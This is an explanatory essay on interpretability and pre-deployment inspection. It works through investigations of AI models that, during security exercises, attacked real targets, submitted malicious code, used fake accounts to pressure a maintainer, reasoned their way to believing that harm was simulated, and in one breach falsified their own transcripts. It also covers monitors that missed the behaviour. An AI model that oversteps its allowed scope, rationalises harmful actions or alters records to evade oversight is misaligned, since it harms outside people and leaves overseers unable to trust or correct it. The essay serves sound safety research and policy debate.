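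To apply the T-lens to the word "probably", for instance, an examiner collects many passages containing it, records the model's activation immediately before each occurrence, and averages these activations into a template. The examiner then compares the template with the activation under study. One common measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between the two:

cosine = (h·t) / (|h| × |t|)

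where h is the activation, t is the template, and |h| and |t| are their lengths. If the template is (3, 4), an activation of (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and resembles it closely. An activation of (4, −3) has a cosine of zero. A high score suggests that the model is in a state like the one that usually comes before "probably", even if it writes another word.

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, T-lens scores for words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", were raised at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched control text. The sentences about simulation contained no hedging words. The difference between the two rates may be real, but if the control rate represents the background level, about 70 per cent of the flagged positions would have been flagged anyway.

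Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not question the simulation or use the word "real". In one case, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the NLA's description referred to a real one.

However, "real" is ambiguous here. An NLA's output might describe a payment page as real because the page loaded properly and had the expected buttons, which would also be true of a good imitation. The 19 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA's output also describes simulated exercises as real.

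The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They counted an answer as showing rationalisation if at least three of five NLA runs found signs of it at ten or more tokens. Of the answers, 103 (4 per cent) met this standard. The NLA sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic acknowledges that the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and the NLA may just have described that argument.

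Anthropic tried to use the internal research model to check for spurious signals. In 210 answers, that model said it would not proceed against a real target but continued with its task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of these answers showed rationalisation by the same standard. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and chose to stop. That result doesn't rule out the harmless reading, because those answers contained no argument for continuing that the NLA could describe.

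Anthropic considers the interpretability results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. The results also do not show whether any hidden doubt affected the model's actions, because both tools detect what an activation contains but not how later layers use it.

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, which is a sensible reason for caution about new tools. But it had also relied on the chain of thought in July, when it concluded that the models were sincerely mistaken. The better evidence for the revised account comes from comparisons across conditions, especially the resampling, which does not require the model to report its own motives. An investigator could have made these comparisons with black-box access and the full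 transcript. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check Anthropic's reading of the text.

### Different models, different reasons

The same methods gave a different explanation for Opus 4.7. Its chain of thought openly described the company's website and users as real. Asked whether it had permission to access the site, it said yes 75 per cent of the time, but it always conceded that it did not when researchers asked who had granted the permission. The researchers then changed the transcript in three ways:

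| Change | Any action against the company | Attempts to alter data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| Banner on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference. So Opus 4.7's mistake was apparently assuming that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. An auditor who thought every incident happened because the model mistook a real setting for a simulation would have tried to correct the wrong problem here.

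In July, Anthropic pointed out that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company, which seemed encouraging. But when researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94 per cent chance within 500. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but the original run was clearly weak evidence that newer models behave better.

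When researchers added an instruction allowing this model to end the exercise if the environment had failed, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. Giving models a way to stop may therefore be a simple part of the remedy for such incidents.

### The audits and the monitor that missed it

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. The company has since added such exercises, but expects that other gaps remain.

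It also ran its monitors on the transcripts to see which would have raised an alarm. One monitor, a version of Opus 4.8 that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50 per cent when researchers hid the reasoning and showed it only the messages, actions and results. Hiding the reasoning would not always help, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

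Classifiers for cyberattacks did much better. Probe scores for the models' actions, excluding the instructions, flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each of the three main transcripts. But many of these turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was doing what the exercise asked. The probes detected hacking, which would be enough to block it in a public product, but they did not distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones, and confusing the two was the central mistake in these incidents.

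### The UK incident

UK AISI's case began on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at its exercises. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

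Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of these runs, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of harm.

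From the start, the institute was more cautious than Anthropic in describing what the model believed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers in August as unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's results. The researchers had the transcript summarised at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and removed wording that misleadingly called real people simulated. They then added up to 16 hints or explicit statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from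 there for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the results of its actions.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the rule of three, its true attack rate under those conditions is at least about 88 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

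The researchers also listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability probably does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which is very close to what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

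They based this conclusion on the model's behaviour, chains of thought and answers to questions. They acknowledge that the last two come from the model under investigation and are hard to verify. The agreement with Anthropic's earlier study is still fairly good evidence, because the incidents were different and neither team's main argument depended on the weak NLA signals.

Their results seem to conflict, because a single unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 statements failed to stop it in UK AISI's. The position of the information may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest result the model had received, whereas UK AISI put its statements in a summary that moved further back in the context with every turn. Anthropic's scope reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns.

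### Why did newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues next built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
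| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Some low rates are less reassuring than they look. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its transcript before the exercise ended. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often if attacking were easier. The later Claude models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

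Both October investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they reached different conclusions about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or evaluation awareness.

Anthropic had already presented evidence for the training explanation in September. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8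 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

This is good evidence that training can reduce the behaviour in tests. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, and training might also have made the model better at recognising such scenarios as tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, while the later Claude models did this much more often. They therefore do not conclude that the improvement came from better alignment.

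Two kinds of suspicion seem to have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it believes nobody will be hurt, whereas one that suspects a test of its alignment may refuse because it believes someone is judging it. In Anthropic's own replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, and only after stating that the environment was fake. Mythos 5 took such actions in 82 per cent of runs. The other two models concluded that the environment was fake less often than Mythos 5, and acted harmfully less often even when they reached that conclusion. These results fit the training explanation but don't exclude the other.

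Interpretability could be more useful on this question than it was on the original incidents. Researchers could steer the newer models away from recognising an alignment test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rerun the exercises. If the models began to attack, awareness of being tested would probably account for much of the improvement. If they still refused, and control directions showed that the steering was working, the case for better training would be much stronger.

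## Should inspection be required before deployment?

Anthropic's audits before release missed the misalignment that its later investigations described, and its interpretability tools then added only weak evidence about the cause. A regulator who wants better checks could require developers to let outsiders inspect a model's internals, to publish what the inspectors find, or to show that the model passes some test of its internals before anyone may use it. The arguments for requiring access are much stronger than the arguments for requiring a model to pass a test.

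### Tests cannot show that a hidden aim is absent

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box audits. An auditor with access to a model's gradients can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. One who can train the model further may bring out abilities that it doesn't normally show. Black-box tests can reveal a fault but give little help in finding its cause. Casper and colleagues also answered the commercial objection to white-box access, arguing that a developer can grant it and still protect its weights, for example by having auditors work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises.

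An auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can, so it is hard to justify giving auditors less except on grounds of cost or security. But this argument supports access rather than interpretability in particular. In the sandbagging game, the blue team's most successful test was to train a model on one correct answer, which required access to the weights but no explanation of what they did.

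Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, go further. Their argument has three steps:

1. Laws and official frameworks increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and lacks catastrophic abilities.
2. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
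3. Tests of outputs therefore cannot establish that a hidden objective is absent, and any evidence that could must come from inside the model.

If a model with a hidden aim would pass every test as reliably as one without it, even a thousand passes should not make an auditor less suspicious. This argument applies only to claims that a model lacks something. One successful attack is enough to show that a model can hack. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for abilities, bias and robustness.

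The second step assumes that the model never reveals its hidden tendencies by mistake during tests. Real models sometimes do, so tests give some evidence about those tendencies, though nobody knows how much.

The first step is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, recommendations and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access assumed by the evidence it accepts with the access outside verifiers can routinely get, and they call any shortfall the audit gap. By that definition, a framework that accepts behavioural evidence has no gap. Yet they rate the Council of Europe's AI convention as only partially verifiable, even though they list it as assuming only behavioural access. Their ratings seem to reflect what someone would need to prove a model safe, which is more than these texts call for. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text and acknowledge that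 the ratings are partly a matter of judgement.

One fair concern about an inspection requirement is how people would interpret compliance. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no standard for the explanations they rely on. A company could comply by supplying saliency maps, including the kind that barely change when the model's weights are randomized.

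### A trial of internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu don't want to make inspection compulsory yet, because they consider interpretability too immature. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the developer would supply three results:

- A probe that detects from the activations whether a prompt calls for such a refusal, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on unseen cases.
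- An experiment that identifies the components behind the refusals. Disabling them must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison with the model before safety training, showing that the probe's direction or the components emerged during that training.

An outside verifier would try to reproduce these results on sealed hardware that keeps the weights secret, using a fixed amount of computing power, perhaps one day on a single H100 chip. The verifier would publish a report even if it could not reproduce them. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments of this kind are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set of tests is not yet feasible for models with 405 billion or more.

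The proposal is limited to claims that a set of test cases can settle, such as "the model refuses requests for weapons". Someone would have to turn "the model has no hidden objective" into something testable before it could qualify. The trial would therefore mostly add internal evidence where behavioural tests already work fairly well.

Seth and Sankarapu think the best objection is that regulators might swap one kind of weak assurance for another that only looks more scientific. They answer that no single result would be decisive, and that three results are less likely to agree by accident. That is true if the results are wrong for different reasons. But if the developer has mislabelled which prompts call for a refusal, all three could agree and be wrong. The danger is greater for deception, because reliable labels are scarce.

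They also say they would change their minds if, over two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if trials showed internal evidence to be no better than well-designed behavioural tests at identifying misaligned models. Results from the automated audits of planted faults already lean towards the second possibility, although they depended heavily on how researchers had planted the fault.

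### Licensing a use instead of a model

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about a model's mechanism should not determine whether anyone may use it. One premise is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment the paper cites, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial problem, consultants using it were 19 percentage points less likely to find a correct solution than those without it. On this view, a licence should cover a particular use, not the model in general.

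Opponents of required inspection also argue that societies already license experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. Surgeons can practise without a theory of how their own minds work, and hospitals and regulators rely on examinations, supervision, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

The alternative they propose has six requirements. This table applies them to the bank's loan model and adds the ratings that Konrad and colleagues gave to American credit regulation:

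| Requirement | What the bank would have to show | Rating of US credit regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Defined domain | Nearly all applications are of the authorised kind | High |
| Checkable outputs | Someone can check recommendations, for example against repayments | Medium |
| Monitoring | A sound plan for detecting failures and changes over time | Low |
| Accountability | A named party is responsible | High |
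| Contestability | Rejected applicants can get reasons and appeal | High |
| Revocation | Set triggers and procedures for withdrawing the model | Medium |

Each requirement scores 1 if the bank meets and documents it and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest score:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A bank that met every requirement except monitoring would average 0.83, but its verification coverage would be 0, so it could not use the model. A score of 1 would only allow the authorities to consider the application. Konrad and colleagues would still let a model whose outputs nobody can check advise a named person who makes the decision.

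Requiring inspection before deployment would be stricter than current practice. Konrad and colleagues rated regulation in five areas, including medicine and criminal justice, and gave every area at least one low rating. Only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, or 9 per cent, had a prospective study to monitor them after release. These gaps weaken the appeal to precedent, because the institutions that supposedly know how to govern opaque human experts have often not built the same controls for AI.

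The comparison with surgeons also has limits. A surgeon fears being sued. A surgeon's bad habit also harms only their own patients, whereas every copy of a model has the same fault. Monitoring and revocation work when harm becomes visible in time to stop it. The bank will see missed payments within months, but a model that waited for a rare chance to do something irreversible might give no such warning.

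Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But they deny that understanding a model is enough to control it. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between detecting information about hazards inside a model and the model's output behaviour. This is a good reason not to assume that inspection will fix a model, but a poor reason to skip inspection before release, since the activations in that study revealed something that the outputs did not.

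### What each kind of evidence is about

Much of this dispute goes away if people who make claims about alignment state the level at which the evidence was collected. Fixed questions test the model. A long conversation tests how the model and a user behave together. Only a study of the bank at work can show whether loan officers notice and correct bad recommendations.

Evidence about one level doesn't automatically apply to another. A safeguard that works with one model may do nothing with another, so the bank would have to repeat its study after changing models. Inspecting activations, like running a benchmark, can't show whether a rejected applicant can get a hearing, and even an excellent appeals process leaves open whether the model has a hidden aim.

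Seth and Sankarapu mainly address claims about a model, while Konrad and colleagues mainly address permission to use one. The bank could reasonably follow Konrad and colleagues in treating inspection as optional, since its uses are narrow and it can measure the results. A developer whose model writes software with little supervision has a weaker case for doing so.

### What interpretability researchers expect

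In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and that there are a huge number to try. He hoped that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. A related argument for inspection is that a clever deceiver could fake good behaviour more easily than it could fake its internal processes.

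Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once accepted this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda thinks interpretability also fails to meet the standard the argument sets for behavioural tests. Current tools make errors in describing a model's activations even when the model isn't trying to disguise them, and an examiner who finds no deception can't tell whether there was none or they missed it.

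A commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get round this by running only that part, which would leave out any deception in the rest. The reply was that existing explanations account for only about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of models they cover.

Nanda expects that no current approach will make superintelligent systems highly safe, by which Nanda means perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Interpretability should be one of several defences. How much it adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and a probe misses 40 per cent. If the failures are independent, only 12 per cent of dangerous models get past both. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 30 per cent still do. Even if all failures were independent,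 developers would need six methods that each missed 30 per cent of dangerous models to catch 99.9 per cent of them.

Nanda is not very confident in this forecast about research, and part of it is already out of date. In 2025, Nanda thought reading a model's chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability, but the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic can do more without writing their reasoning down.

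Another commenter gave a good reason to expect inspection to be more useful in practice than in experiments. Companies work hard to make a released model sound friendly, while researchers who plant faults in models for experiments put much less effort into this. The advantage of inspecting a released model's activations over reading its text may therefore be larger than experiments suggest. In reply, researchers who work on AI control, which aims to keep a model safe to use even if it is misaligned, proposed relying on neither the activations nor the text and concentrating on what the model is unable to do.

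### Convincing the people who decide

An inspector who finds something worrying inside a model still has to persuade others to act. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could do this without behavioural evidence. An executive can read a transcript in which a model blackmails someone, but has to trust several technical judgements to accept that a feature labelled "deception" represents deception.

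On this view, an internal finding is mainly useful for deciding which behavioural tests to run, as a steering result is in an audit for discrimination.

But a regulator who always required a behavioural demonstration would miss some of the faults that inspection is supposed to find. If a model misbehaves only when its inputs strongly indicate that nobody is watching, testers may never reproduce the behaviour. The standard of proof could instead depend on the action being considered. An unexplained internal signal might justify a delay, closer monitoring or a narrower release, even if it would not justify telling the public that the model is deceptive.

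### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

For years, many interpretability researchers hoped to explain a whole network in terms of its parts. Google DeepMind's team has largely given up that approach for what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. It starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and tries more complicated ones only when those fail.

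In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. Nanda also praised probes as a boring technique that works in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach rewards whatever beats a black-box method on some measure, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that people can rarely predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Both objections matter for deciding what research to fund, but they matter less to an auditor who has to assess a model this month and should use whichever tool works best.

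Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. It now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is the growing number of incidents to investigate.

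Seth and Sankarapu, writing before Anthropic's announcement, described Google DeepMind's change as part of a retreat from verification and treated Anthropic as the main exception. "Retreat" seems the wrong word, because the two teams have turned from complete explanations, which no regulator could have used yet, to tools much like the probes in Seth and Sankarapu's own trial. But the teams' new priorities make it less likely that anyone will soon be able to certify a whole model by inspecting its internals.

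### What outside evaluators can inspect now

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence Article 55 accepts as test results and documentation. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required third-party safety assessments. The law that replaced it, SB-53, relies on disclosure and incident reports. Seth and Sankarapu say that verifiers under current laws generally get access only to a model's behaviour.

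Any deeper inspection depends on what companies agree to. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, several companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives some of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

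The exception for architecture could matter a lot for white-box work, because a detailed account of a mechanism might reveal how the developer built the model, which a behavioural result rarely does. The most informative internal findings could therefore be the hardest to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. One of their questions is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's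 own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, but Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

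The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how limited access can hinder investigators. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of those METR evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages, so there is no sign that anyone looked inside the model, though someone may have.

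OpenAI might have been able to prevent the breach without inspection. It believes its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier. A rule requiring inspection before release would not have helped, because OpenAI did not intend to put this research model into production. Apollo Research warns more generally that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before the public can use it. An effective requirement would have to apply from the start of internal use. It should also oblige developers to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, so that investigators can run it again and examine its activations.
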